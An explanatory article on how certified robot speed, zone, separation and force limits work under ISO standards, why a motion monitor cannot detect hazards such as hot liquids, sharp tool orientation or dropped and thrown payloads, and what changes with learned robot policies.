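# Hazards a robot can cause while staying within its certified speed and zone limits

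## What certified speed and zone limits check

Certified limits restrict how fast a robot may move, where it may go, how close it may come to a person and how hard it may press against one. A safety-rated function, which is a control function built and assessed to a stated reliability, enforces each limit. The controller's motion monitor compares the robot's measured motion with the limits and triggers a stop when the robot crosses one. These functions protect people mainly from impact and crushing, but a robot can also hurt people in ways that have little to do with its speed or position. An arm moving slowly inside its permitted zone can still drop a casting on someone's foot, carry a hot pan past someone's face or hand someone the wrong bottle.

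The main rules for industrial robots are the two parts of ISO 10218. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* treats the robot as an incomplete machine, while ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the whole robot application, including the workpieces and the task program. The current edition is the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). It includes most of ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (ISO/TS 15066, 2016), which covered robots that share a workspace with people.

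### Harm, hazard and risk

The basic terms come from ISO 12100, the general standard for the safety of machinery, which defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm (ISO, 2010). Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity. A hazard can therefore remain while the risk from it falls, for instance when a blade stays sharp but people rarely come near it. The standard does not cover damage to property, domestic animals or the environment, so a robot that spills water on a floor causes no harm in this sense unless someone slips and is hurt.

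ISO assumes that a hazard will sooner or later lead to harm if nobody takes protective measures. Designers take these measures in a fixed order. They first try to remove the hazard or reduce the risk through the design itself, then add guards and protective devices, and finally warn the user about what is left. The risk that remains after these measures is called the residual risk. Certified limits mostly belong to the second step, because ISO's list of protective devices includes limiting devices, which keep a machine from exceeding a designed limit.

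### Speed limits

Sensors in a robot arm measure the angle of each joint. The controller calculates how fast each joint is turning from successive readings, then uses the arm's geometry to calculate the position and speed of points further out. The most important of these is the tool centre point, usually the tip of the end-effector, which is the gripper or tool at the end of the arm. ISO defines the tool centre point relative to the surface on which the end-effector is mounted, so someone has to enter its location as a setting. If a technician fits a longer tool without updating the setting, the controller keeps calculating the speed of a point that is no longer the tip.

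Speed monitoring compares the computed speed with a maximum. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. They note that Part 2 now distinguishes "reduced speed", which may not exceed 250 mm/s, from "monitored speed", which can have a different limit. Reduced speed is the traditional limit for manual operation, when a person stands close to the arm to teach or adjust it. At 250 mm/s the arm takes one second to move 25 cm, which usually leaves time to pull a hand away, and it has one sixteenth of the kinetic energy it would have at 1 m/s.

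When the speed exceeds the limit, the monitor commands a protective stop. This differs from an emergency stop, which a person starts with a single action such as pressing a red button. Some stops cut power to the motors immediately, some brake the arm under power and then cut the power, and others brake the arm and leave the power on.

### Axis and zone limits

Axis and zone limits use the same joint readings to confine the robot in space. An axis limit compares the angle of one joint with a permitted range. A zone limit compares the computed position of the tool, and often of other parts of the arm, with a boundary such as a virtual wall or box. The 2011 edition called these functions "safety-rated soft axis and space limiting". Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition replaces the term with software-based limiting and dynamic limiting. A dynamic limit can change during operation,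 so a robot may use one half of a table while a person loads the other.

Crossing the boundary also triggers a protective stop, but the arm keeps moving for some distance after the monitor detects the crossing. An arm that travels at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs another 25 cm, plus whatever it covers before the brakes act. The integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a working installation, has to set the boundary back by that amount. The 2025 edition adds two safety functions for this purpose, which limit the stopping time and the stopping distance. If a robot lacks these functions, the manufacturer must measure its stopping time and distance at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of maximum speed, payload and reach.

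### Monitored standstill

Sometimes a person has to reach into the robot's space for a few seconds, for example to load a part, and a full shutdown would waste time. Under monitored standstill, the robot holds still with its motors powered while the monitor checks that the joints don't move. If a joint moves beyond a small tolerance, the monitor cuts the power. Once the person has left, the robot can resume its program. The 2011 edition called this function the safety-rated monitored stop.

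### Separation monitoring

Speed and zone limits take no account of where people are. Separation monitoring measures the distance between the robot and the nearest detected person, compares it with a required minimum, and slows or stops the robot so that it comes to rest before the person can reach it. This requires sensors beyond those in the joints. Marvel and Norcross's *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* describes these as external observer systems that integrators build into the cell.

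*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a horizontally mounted laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at its nominal speed when nobody is in either field. When a person enters the warning field, the controller reduces the speed linearly as they approach the protective field, so the robot runs at half speed when they are halfway across. At the edge of the protective field, the speed reaches zero and the robot goes into a monitored stop.

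How large must the protective field be? The answer depends on the protective separation distance. In the extract from ISO/TS 15066 that the website Certifico reproduces, this is the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot system and any person in the shared workspace. The specification computes it as a sum of six terms:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

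- $S_h$ is the human approach, the distance a person covers between the moment of detection and the moment the robot has stopped.
- $S_r$ is the robot's travel during the reaction time, before braking begins.
- $S_s$ is the robot's travel while it brakes.
- $C$ is the intrusion allowance, the distance a hand or arm can reach into the field before the sensor registers it.
- $Z_d$ is the uncertainty in the measured position of the person.
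- $Z_r$ is the uncertainty in the position of the robot.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the formulas for this distance moved into Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025. That annex is normative, so the standard now requires the calculation.

For example, suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 s, then brakes at 2.0 m/s² and stops 0.5 s later. In those 0.6 s, the person covers 0.96 m, and the robot covers 0.10 m before braking and 0.25 m during it. The first three terms come to 1.31 m, and nearly three quarters of that is the person's own walking, so a slow stop requires a lot of space even when the robot travels only a short way.

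ISO 13855, the standard on placing protective devices, sets the speed of a walking body at 1.6 m/s. It sets the speed of a reaching hand or arm at 2.0 m/s, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), which also gives the intrusion allowance for a light curtain as 8(d − 14) mm, where d is the smallest object in millimetres that the curtain reliably detects. A curtain with a resolution of 30 mm thus adds 128 mm. ISO revised the formula in the 2024 edition, which uses separate terms for reach and for supplementary distances and never allows less than 100 mm, according to Drives and Controls' *safety standard en iso 13855*. ISO 10218-2:2025 still refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855.

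The inputs can drift after installation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which the reaction time grows by 60 ms, the available braking falls to 1.2 m/s² and the sensing uncertainty rises by 0.10 m. The required distance grows by 0.956 m to about 2.86 m. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the increase, the slower reaction for 0.156 m and the added sensing uncertainty for the rest. A person measured at 2.0 m had about 10 cm to spare under the original conditions and is now about 86 cm too close, but a monitor that still uses the old figures would let the robot continue.

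Engineers can also turn the formula round and ask how fast the robot may move at a given distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) takes this approach, with a single allowance $C$ for the uncertainty of the sensors. Solving for the robot's speed towards the person gives

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a_s T_r)^2 + 2a_s(S - C)} - a_s T_r - v_h$$

where $S$ is the current distance, $v_h$ the person's speed, $a_s$ the robot's deceleration and $T_r$ the reaction time. With the numbers of the example, and counting distance beyond the allowance, the robot may move at 1.0 m/s when the person is 1.31 m away, at 0.77 m/s at 1.0 m and at 0.34 m/s at 0.5 m.

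These checks use a simple model of how people move. The usual calculation assumes that the person approaches at a constant speed. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead assumes constant acceleration and predicts the smallest distance between the person and the robot while the robot brakes. Real human movement is jerkier than either assumption implies, and the method relies on the allowance $C$ to cover the difference.

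### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting permits contact and keeps it mild. The robot estimates the contact force, typically from joint torques or motor currents, and stops when the estimate passes a threshold. Since a stop takes time, the integrator also has to limit the speed in advance so that the first blow stays tolerable. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* describes the reasoning, which treats the struck body part as a spring. If the part tolerates a force $F_{max}$ and has stiffness $k$, it can absorb the energy $F_{max}^2/2k$. Setting this equal to the kinetic energy of the collision gives the highest permissible speed:

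$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}$$

Here $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. With round figures of 100 N for force, 25,000 N/m for stiffness and 4 kg for the combined mass $\mu$, the speed limit is about 0.32 m/s.

The 2025 standard lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. Hartmann and colleagues describe how it distinguishes quasi-static contact, where the robot clamps a body part that cannot escape, from transient contact, where it can recoil. The integrator must measure forces and pressures on the finished application, because a robot with a low force limit can still concentrate that force on a sharp edge.

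The calculation also needs the mass of the payload, meaning whatever the robot is holding or carrying. ISO uses "payload" more broadly, for the mass of everything attached to the arm, including the end-effector and the workpiece. Under either definition, the controller uses a figure that somebody has set, and it treats two objects of equal weight and balance the same way.

### What a performance level certifies

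A speed or zone limit protects people only if the circuit that enforces it works. ISO 13849-1 therefore grades the safety-related parts of control systems by how unlikely they are to fail dangerously, from performance level a (lowest) to e (highest). At level d, the probability of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour of operation, or an average of more than 114 years of continuous running before a dangerous failure. Designers achieve this with duplicated channels, reliable components and automatic fault detection.

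ISO 10218-1:2025 requires level d for most robots but only level b for its new Class I, which covers robots with a moving mass of up to 10 kg, a force of up to 50 N and a speed of up to 250 mm/s. While the standard was being revised, KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* argued for deriving the level from a risk assessment instead of setting a rigid requirement. KAN is the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation.

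The performance level rates how reliably a safety function will work when it is needed. ISO defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk, and the performance level concerns only that failure. It does not certify that the limit itself is well chosen. The 2025 edition requires safeguards for the stored settings, such as checksums, which reveal whether somebody has altered a limit but not whether it was too generous from the start. The rating also does not cover the task, so a level d rating for the speed monitor on an arm that pours acid does not show that the pouring is safe.

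### Learned policies and the appeal of fixed limits

A conventional industrial robot repeats a program that an engineer can read. A learned policy is a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into robot motion, after training on demonstrations or by trial and error. Its behaviour depends on what the camera picks up, and no engineer can list every possible movement in advance. Fixed limits are attractive for learned policies because the monitor checks measured motion, whatever produced it. Developers can retrain the network without changing the monitor, and the evidence that the monitor is reliable still holds as long as the hardware and settings stay the same.

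The separation is clearest for an arm bolted to the floor, which can lock its brakes and stay in place. A humanoid robot that cuts its power may fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride, so the separation distance depends on worst-case measurements of an uncertified chain. The paper argues that established methods can assess the sensors and the external safety controller, but it does not claim certification for the complete robot.

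### What the monitor reads

Not every robot has all the functions above, but even a full set draws on a short list of quantities.

| Quantity | Does the motion monitor read it? |
|---|---|
| Joint angles and speeds | Yes, from sensors in the joints |
| Position and speed of the tool point | Yes, computed from the joint angles and the tool setting |
| Distance to people | Only with separation monitoring, and only for people the sensors detect |
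| Contact force | Only with power and force limiting |
| Weight of the payload | Usually as a figure that somebody has set |
| What the robot is holding | No |
| How firmly it is holding it | No; a gripper may have its own sensor, separate from the motion limits |
| How hot or sharp the object is | No |
| What the movement is for | No |

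## Why a limit on motion cannot express every hazard

A motion monitor has to treat two situations alike if they give it identical readings, even when only one of them is dangerous. It therefore either permits the harmful movement or stops the harmless one. Making its circuits more reliable does not change this.

### The argument

Let the situation $s$ be everything that affects whether someone gets hurt: the arm, whatever it holds, the other objects and the people nearby. The monitor receives only the record $x(s)$ of motion and detected separation up to the present. Its decision is a function $M$ of that record, and is either allow or stop. The argument has three premises.

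1. The decision depends only on the record and the stored settings.
2. Two situations, $s_1$ and $s_2$, can produce the same record under the same settings, so that $x(s_1) = x(s_2)$.
3. The robot's next movement hurts someone in $s_1$ and nobody in $s_2$.

It follows that $M(x(s_1)) = M(x(s_2))$. If the common value is "allow", the person in $s_1$ gets hurt. If it is "stop", the robot cannot do harmless work in $s_2$.

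Supervisory control theory, which describes a machine as a sequence of events, contains a general version of this argument. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, call two histories "lookalike" if they differ only in events that the supervisor cannot observe. A supervisor can enforce a specification exactly only if the specification permits the same next events after two lookalike histories. This is because the supervisor issues the same control action after both, as Lima (2002) explains in *Discrete Event Dynamic Systems Supervisory Control*.

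Suppose someone can fill a cup without the monitor detecting it. The histories "lift" and "fill, lift" then produce the same observations, so a supervisor that relies on those observations cannot enforce a rule that permits tilting after "lift" but forbids it after "fill, lift".

### Testing the premises on a cup and a screwdriver

A robot arm that carries a cup at 200 mm/s towards someone sitting at a table and tilts it above their lap will scald them if the cup holds boiling water, but not if it is empty. The joint angles, the speeds and the distance to the person are the same in both cases.

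The weights differ, however, and some robots could detect this. A quarter of a litre of water weighs about 2.5 N, and at a reach of 0.8 m it adds about 2 N·m to the torque at the shoulder joint. A monitor that reads only angles and speeds cannot detect the extra torque. A force-limiting robot might, but the difference can fall within the margin of its force limit. According to ABB's safety manual, *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), the force monitor by default accounts for the mass of the tool but not for any load in it, so users have to allow for the load when they set the limit. Even an exact weight measurement would not identify the hazard, because a cup of cold water can weigh the same as a cup of hot water.

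A robot arm can hold out a screwdriver to a worker either handle-first or point-first. If the gripper holds the screwdriver at its balance point, turning it end for end doesn't change its weight, centre of mass or resistance to rotation. The joint torques are therefore the same in both cases until the screwdriver touches someone.

A monitor with memory would still base its decision only on the record and the settings, because the record already includes the past. If the monitor decided partly at random, it would still stop both movements with the same probability.

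The premise that two situations can give the same record is easier to challenge, because engineers can add sensors. A new sensor helps only if its signal differs between the two situations, and a camera's signal often does not. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm tip an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice, and trained models to predict spills. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made that mistake for one movement.

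### Limits strict enough for every situation

One objection is that the limits could be low enough to be safe whatever the robot is holding. If $v_{max}(s)$ is the highest safe speed in situation $s$, the speed limit that covers every situation with the same record is the smallest of these values:

$$v_{safe} = \min_{s}\, v_{max}(s)$$

Setting the limit for the worst case works when that case is not much worse than the ordinary one. In the earlier example of power and force limiting, a combined mass of 4 kg gave a limit of 0.32 m/s. If an unknown payload could raise the mass to 6 kg, the limit would fall to 0.26 m/s, and the robot would lose less than a fifth of its speed. Strict separation can also work. When a fence keeps everyone out of reach, an arm can swing a hot pan or a blade at full speed without touching anyone, though it might still throw something over the fence.

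The same approach fails for the screwdriver. A flat tip measuring 6 mm by 1 mm has a fiftieth of the area of a 3 cm² patch of handle, so the permitted force has to fall from 100 N to 2 N to keep the pressure on the skin equal. The formula then gives a speed limit of about 6 mm/s, at which a movement of half a metre takes about 80 seconds. A force of 2 N is also less than the weight of the water in the cup. ABB excludes contact surfaces smaller than 1 cm² from its calculation of contact limits, and the screwdriver tip is only 0.06 cm².

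Other hazards do not shrink at all when the robot slows down. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) contrasts two household tasks. A robot carrying coffee can avoid a laptop by going around it, but the paper treats putting a metal cup in a microwave for heating as hazardous whatever path the arm takes. A zone limit could keep the arm out of the microwave, but then the robot could not heat soup in a ceramic bowl either.

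A robot can cause harm by standing still. Kim and colleagues had an arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate, where the wax would overheat unless the arm lifted the pan, so a speed limit of zero would have guaranteed overheating. A learned safety filter with a thermal camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while a filter with only an ordinary camera failed in 85 per cent of them.

Strict limits work as a defence where distance or low speed removes the harm in every case and the robot can still do its job. Elsewhere, they reduce injuries but also reduce the work the robot gets done. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) notes that overly conservative stops can reduce efficiency even in factories.

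### What zones, tool directions and payload settings add

Another objection is that the settings already contain some information about the task. Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* also lists limits on tool orientation, momentum and power. None of these limits is defined in terms of an object, but people set them with objects in mind. For example, an integrator who draws a plane in front of an oven has built the oven's position into the monitor.

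A fixed zone stays correct only while the scene stays the same. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of a robot carrying water above a laptop. A shelf between them lowers the risk by shielding the laptop, but a fixed zone above the laptop would stop the robot with or without the shelf. If someone moves the laptop, the zone stays where it was and no longer protects it.

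A tool-direction limit can keep a permanently mounted screwdriver from pointing at an operator. In Universal Robots' *Tool Direction*, the user defines a cone with a fixed orientation relative to the robot's base, and the tool has to point within it. The controller takes the pointing direction from the configured tool centre point. When a gripper picks up a loose screwdriver, however, the configured direction is still the gripper's, whether the handle or the tip sticks out.

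Payload settings can distinguish the empty cup from the full one. ABB offers a function on one of its collaborative arms that checks the payload. The robot enters one of up to four zones reserved for changing the load, the program specifies the new load, and the arm makes a short straight movement while the controller compares the measured joint torques with predicted ones. Users can enter up to eight payloads, and the results are undefined for any other. The function does not detect a change of load outside the reserved zones.

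The same safety package allows up to 16 tools, so with eight payloads there are at most 128 combinations of tool and load. Each combination can have its own limits, which is useful in a factory cell with a dozen known parts. But these limits cannot distinguish between loads that share a combination. A cup of cold water and a cup of boiling water can have the same payload entry, and both pass the torque check.

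An integrator could also enter the handle-first and point-first screwdrivers as separate tools. Another device would then have to detect which way round the screwdriver is and send a reliable signal to the controller. This would solve the problem for screwdrivers by giving the monitor an input it lacked. Monitors that recognise objects are based on the same idea.

### Fixed programs and learned policies

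Factories have used motion limits for years without a monitor that can recognise a screwdriver. This works because a monitor has to distinguish two situations only if both can occur. If a rack holds every screwdriver in the same position and the program always grips it the same way, the integrator can check once that the handle faces the operator, so the robot won't present it point first in normal operation.

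The introduction to ISO 10218-2:2025 explains that robot applications vary too much for any list to cover every significant hazard. It contrasts a small, harmful payload, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The integrator's assessment has to establish which kind of payload the robot will handle.

The assessment assumes that people can work out in advance what the robot will be holding, and how, during each movement. A fixed program supports this assumption because it specifies the order of the work and how the robot grips each part. A learned policy does not, since it may pick up the same screwdriver by the handle one time and by the shaft the next. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that such a policy can also misinterpret an instruction or respond to an object that isn't there. For robots with open-ended tasks, Sinha, Dixit and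 colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, consider it infeasible to list every constraint that depends on what objects are and how people use them.

An operator can rule out some of these hazards by controlling what enters the cell. For example, a robot running a learned policy to sort empty plastic bottles behind a locked door has no boiling water to spill. The policy also has inputs that the monitor lacks, and it may well learn to keep a steaming cup level. But that protection comes from the policy, which the monitor's performance level does not cover.

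To check before deployment whether a policy behaves safely, *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) proposes splitting the robot's software into a large controller and a small safety module that produces the final action. Verification then identifies the inputs for which the small module is guaranteed to satisfy a stated specification. The guarantee covers only the inputs that reach this module, so if the large controller passes on the same signals for a hot cup and a cold one, the specification cannot distinguish between them, just as a limit on motion cannot.

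### Broken monitors, wrong settings and overruns

The identical-inputs problem differs from three more familiar failures that could occur when an arm carries a pan of boiling water under a speed limit of 250 mm/s. A hardware fault could disable the speed monitor, a technician could have entered the limit as 2,500 instead of 250, or the arm could overrun a zone boundary while braking even though the monitor works.

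Each of these failures can be fixed within the monitor or its settings by duplicating circuits, testing the finished installation, or setting the boundary further back. ABB requires the tests and warns against relying on an unvalidated configuration for personal safety.

Even if the monitor works and the limit is 250 mm/s as intended, the arm can injure someone by pouring the water over their hand while moving at 200 mm/s inside its zone. None of those remedies would prevent this injury. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that household robots can lose their protection even when every component behaves as designed.

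### Four routes to harm

The remaining hazards have little in common except that the permitted motion does not reveal them. *Physical AI* (2026) observes that crushing a cup, reaching for an object that has since moved, and mixing incompatible cleaning agents have different causes, warning signals and safeguards. Sorting the hazards by how the harm reaches a person is therefore useful.

An object can hit someone after the gripper releases it. Gravity and momentum then determine its path, and a protective stop halts only the arm. This can happen even if the robot was stationary, because a falling object gets its energy from the height of the drop.

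An object can also cause harm while the robot still holds it, through its edge, heat or mass. Mavrakis, Ghalamzan and Stolkin (2017), in *Safe Robotic Grasping*, point out that even an arm certified as safe around people may become dangerous once it picks up something heavy or sharp. The grasp matters too. They simulated an arm moving a 0.43 kg test object at the same speed and along the same path each time, with sliding weights on the object to represent 20 different grasps. The effective mass, which governs the force of a collision, changed with the arrangement of the weights, although the total mass did not.

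A robot can also cause harm through the results of its task, even if it handles every object gently. For example, it may leave a blanket on a heater or combine bleach with ammonia. Sinha and colleagues note that such harm tends to appear long after the mistake, when the arm may already be parked. Harm can also spread through objects that the robot never touches. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher, which drags the pitcher off the table. They propose giving robots the same request in pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the cord can pull the pitcher. Spills are also harm of this kind, since they usually result from where and how the robot carries out its task.

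Finally, people can hurt themselves by reacting to the robot. Sinha and colleagues observe that a robot can feel unsafe without causing a physical hazard, for instance when users cannot predict its response to a command. A movement that leaves one worker calm may startle another who did not expect it. Someone who jumps back from the arm can trip over a pallet while the separation monitor registers the growing distance as safer.

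## Dropped and thrown payloads

When a gripper loses its payload, the robot drops it if the arm is still and throws it if the arm is moving. In both cases a protective stop comes too late, because it halts only the arm. A firmly held payload can also exceed the certified limits even when the arm stays within them. A long pipe can stick out of the permitted zone, or its far end can move much faster than the tool centre point that the motion monitor checks.

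### Landing distance and impact energy

Suppose the gripper lets go of an object of mass $m$ at height $h$ while the arm moves horizontally at speed $v$. The object falls to the floor in a time $t$ given by $h = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s², so $t = \sqrt{2h/g}$. If air resistance is negligible, it keeps its horizontal speed during the fall and lands at a distance

$$d = v\sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

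from the point below the release. It starts with kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ and gains $mgh$ on the way down, so it hits the floor with

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + mgh$$

For a 5 kg payload at a height of 1.5 m, the formulas give these values:

| Speed of the arm at release | Landing distance | Impact energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 73.6 J |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.14 m | 73.7 J |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.55 m | 76.1 J |
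| 2.0 m/s | 1.11 m | 83.6 J |

A payload dropped from a height of about 1.5 m reaches the floor at about 5.4 m/s even if the arm is stationary, which is more than 20 times the reduced speed of 0.25 m/s. Cutting the arm's speed from 2 m/s to 0.25 m/s reduces the horizontal distance a released payload travels by seven eighths, but reduces its impact energy by only about 12 per cent. A lower speed limit therefore shrinks the area in which the payload can hit someone, but does very little to protect a person standing inside that area.

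A limit on height is more effective, since the energy of a drop is proportional to the height. From 0.3 m, the same payload lands with 14.7 J. An integrator can set this limit with an ordinary zone function if the task allows it, but a robot that stacks shelves has to lift things. Low drops can also cause serious injuries. RecallCheck's *Ellwood Texas Forge Navasota, LLC* reproduces a US accident report from March 2025 in which a worker raised a part about 10 inches (25 cm) with a magnetic lifting device and reached underneath. The part came off the magnet and crushed the worker's index finger, and the worker lost some of the finger. The device was a lifting aid, not a robot, but a robot with a magnetic gripper could drop a part the same way.

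The distance formula assumes a horizontal release. If the arm is swinging upwards, the payload can travel further, up to $(v/g)\sqrt{v^2 + 2gh}$. At 2 m/s this adds 7 cm, but at 10 m/s it raises the distance from 5.5 m to 11.6 m. Both formulas ignore air resistance, which seems reasonable for compact objects over a few metres. In *Learning to Throw* (2026), a drone slung a payload from a cable at targets up to 2.5 m away. A ballistic calculation from the measured position and velocity at release matched the landing points to within millimetres.

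The separation-distance formula includes the distances the robot and the person travel, but not the distance a released object travels. In the earlier example, the robot moves at 1.0 m/s, the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, and braking begins 0.1 s after the sensor detects the person 1.31 m away. If the gripper loses a payload at a height of 1.5 m just as braking begins, the payload continues forward at 1.0 m/s and hits the person about 0.4 s later, after falling 0.8 m to about thigh height. The arm still stops just before the person reaches it. The allowances for intrusion and sensor uncertainty, which the example left out, would add some room, but integrators don't size them for flying objects.

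### Payloads longer than the tool

*Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), says most robot makers provide a function that monitors reduced speed at the mounting flange, the plate at the end of the arm where the gripper attaches. When the whole arm turns about its base, the speed of each point increases with its distance from the axis. If the flange is 0.8 m from the axis and moves at 250 mm/s, the end of a pipe that projects 1.2 m farther out moves at 625 mm/s.

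Turning the wrist can move the far end of a long payload much faster than the tool centre point. A tool centre point 0.1 m from the wrist axis reaches the 250 mm/s speed limit when the wrist turns at 2.5 radians per second. At that rate, the end of a pipe 1.2 m from the same axis moves at 3 m/s, twelve times the limit. A separate limit on the speed of the wrist joint would slow the pipe, but only if the integrator chose the value with a long payload in mind.

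The pipe can also extend 1.2 m past a zone boundary while the gripper stays inside. Safety guidance counts the workpiece as part of the moving robot. DGUV defines the maximum space as all the space that the robot's moving parts, end-effector and workpiece can sweep. ABB's *Limiting devices for industrial robot cells* gives a minimum clearance of 200 mm to a fence with a 40 mm mesh, measured from the outer edge of a space that includes the tool and workpiece.

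For a known payload, the integrator can set the tool centre point at the payload's far end or move the zone boundary inwards. The correct setting depends on where the robot grips the payload. A 2 m pipe gripped in the middle projects 1 m on each side, while one gripped at the end projects nearly 2 m on one side. Settings based on the longest pipe held by its end cover both cases, but they slow the robot and reduce its working area.

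### How a gripper loses its payload

Most finger grippers hold an object by friction. The object starts to slide when its weight, or the force needed to accelerate it, exceeds the friction the pads can provide. It can also rotate between the pads if the robot holds it away from its centre of mass. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a review of touch sensing, identifies both kinds of slip as major causes of grasp failure. Worn pads, oil and dust reduce friction, and the joint sensors cannot detect the change.

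A suction cup holds an object because the air pressure outside the cup is higher than the pressure inside. A cup 5 cm across with an internal pressure 60 kPa below atmospheric can hold about 118 N, which is ample for a 5 kg payload weighing 49 N. If air leaks in through a scratch or a porous surface, the pressure difference shrinks and the holding force falls in proportion. The payload drops when the difference falls to 25 kPa.

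A power failure can open a gripper that needs electricity or compressed air to stay closed. A working gripper can also release an object too early if the controller commands it to open before the object rests on anything or while the arm is still moving.

### Stops that cause drops

A protective stop can itself make the gripper lose its payload, because braking adds to the force that the grip has to supply. Suppose two fingers each press on the object with force $N$, and the coefficient of friction is $\mu$. Each pad can resist sliding up to $\mu N$, so together they resist $2\mu N$. While the arm is at rest, they only have to support the weight $mg$. If the arm brakes horizontally with deceleration $a$, parallel to the pads, they also have to supply a sideways force $ma$. The two forces are at right angles, so their combined size is $m\sqrt{g^2 + a^2}$, and the grip force needed from each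 finger is

$$N = \frac{m\sqrt{g^2 + a^2}}{2\mu}$$

For a 5 kg payload and a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with 49 N at rest. Stopping horizontal motion from 2 m/s in 0.1 s, a deceleration of 20 m/s², raises the required force to 111 N, about 2.3 times as much. If the arm was moving downwards, the braking force adds directly to the weight, and the grip must be three times as strong as at rest. A horizontal stop from 0.25 m/s in the same time requires only 3 per cent more force than at rest. Speed limits are therefore much better at preventing this kind of drop than at reducing the impact of a dropped payload.

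A designer might fit a gripper with twice the force needed at rest. That grip holds up to a horizontal deceleration of 17 m/s², which the stop from 2 m/s exceeds. If wear reduces the pads' friction coefficient from 0.5 to 0.4, slipping begins at about 12 m/s². The gripper does not always lose the payload if its grip falls slightly short. With unworn pads, the payload would slide a little over 1 cm during the stop and the grip could then catch it, assuming that friction stays as high once sliding begins, though in practice it is usually lower.

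Braking more gently protects the grip but takes more room. If the same arm stops in 0.4 s, the required grip is only 12 per cent above the resting value. The arm then travels 0.4 m while braking instead of 0.1 m, and a person walking towards it covers another 0.48 m, so the separation distance grows by 0.78 m. But DGUV notes that EU machinery law and the standard on electrical equipment both require emergency stops to act "as quickly as possible", a phrase it considers open to interpretation. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also calls for a "normal stop" for routine use, such as at the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, this stop should avoid unintentionally releasing the load.

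Experiments with suction grippers show that fast motion can break a grip without a hardware fault. In *GOMP-ST* (2022), an arm with four suction cups carried steel blocks along paths planned for the shortest possible time, and the inertial forces tore a block off the cups. The paper's planner learns from trial lifts which accelerations break the suction, then keeps the arm's acceleration below those levels. *Critically fast pick-and-place with suction cups* (2018) used a physical model of the cup for the same purpose. A robot moved a 0.55 kg object along 20 randomly generated paths at close to the maximum speed its hardware allowed, and the object never slipped or fell.

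These planners control only the motion they plan. A protective stop can interrupt that motion at any moment, with a deceleration the planner did not set. Someone therefore has to check whether the weakest expected grip would hold the payload through the hardest possible stop.

### Accident records

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, lists "struck-by projectiles" as a hazard of robot applications in its technical manual for inspectors and names part release and gripper failure among the causes. None of the manual's four example accidents involves a dropped payload. In three of them the robot struck a worker, and in the fourth it pinned one against a post.

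OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include a worker whose chest was crushed by a robot arm in 2024 and another whose head was crushed in a die in 2023. DGUV's figures for Germany from 2005 to 2012 separate serious accidents from other notifiable ones, but do not show how many involved a falling or thrown payload. These sources establish dropped payloads as a recognised hazard, but do not show how often they injure people. If someone was injured while reaching in to fetch a dropped part, such records might not link the injury to the drop.

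Past records of dropped and thrown payloads come largely from robots running fixed programs in fenced cells, where people are rarely underneath a payload. They are a poor guide to the risk from a robot that carries unfamiliar objects through a kitchen or a shared workshop.

### What a learned policy changes

With a fixed program, the integrator can weigh the part, measure its friction against the gripper pads and test the worst-case stop. A learned policy may pick up objects that nobody has tested. It might grasp a bottle by its wet neck, or a hammer so far from its head that the hammer twists out of the fingers.

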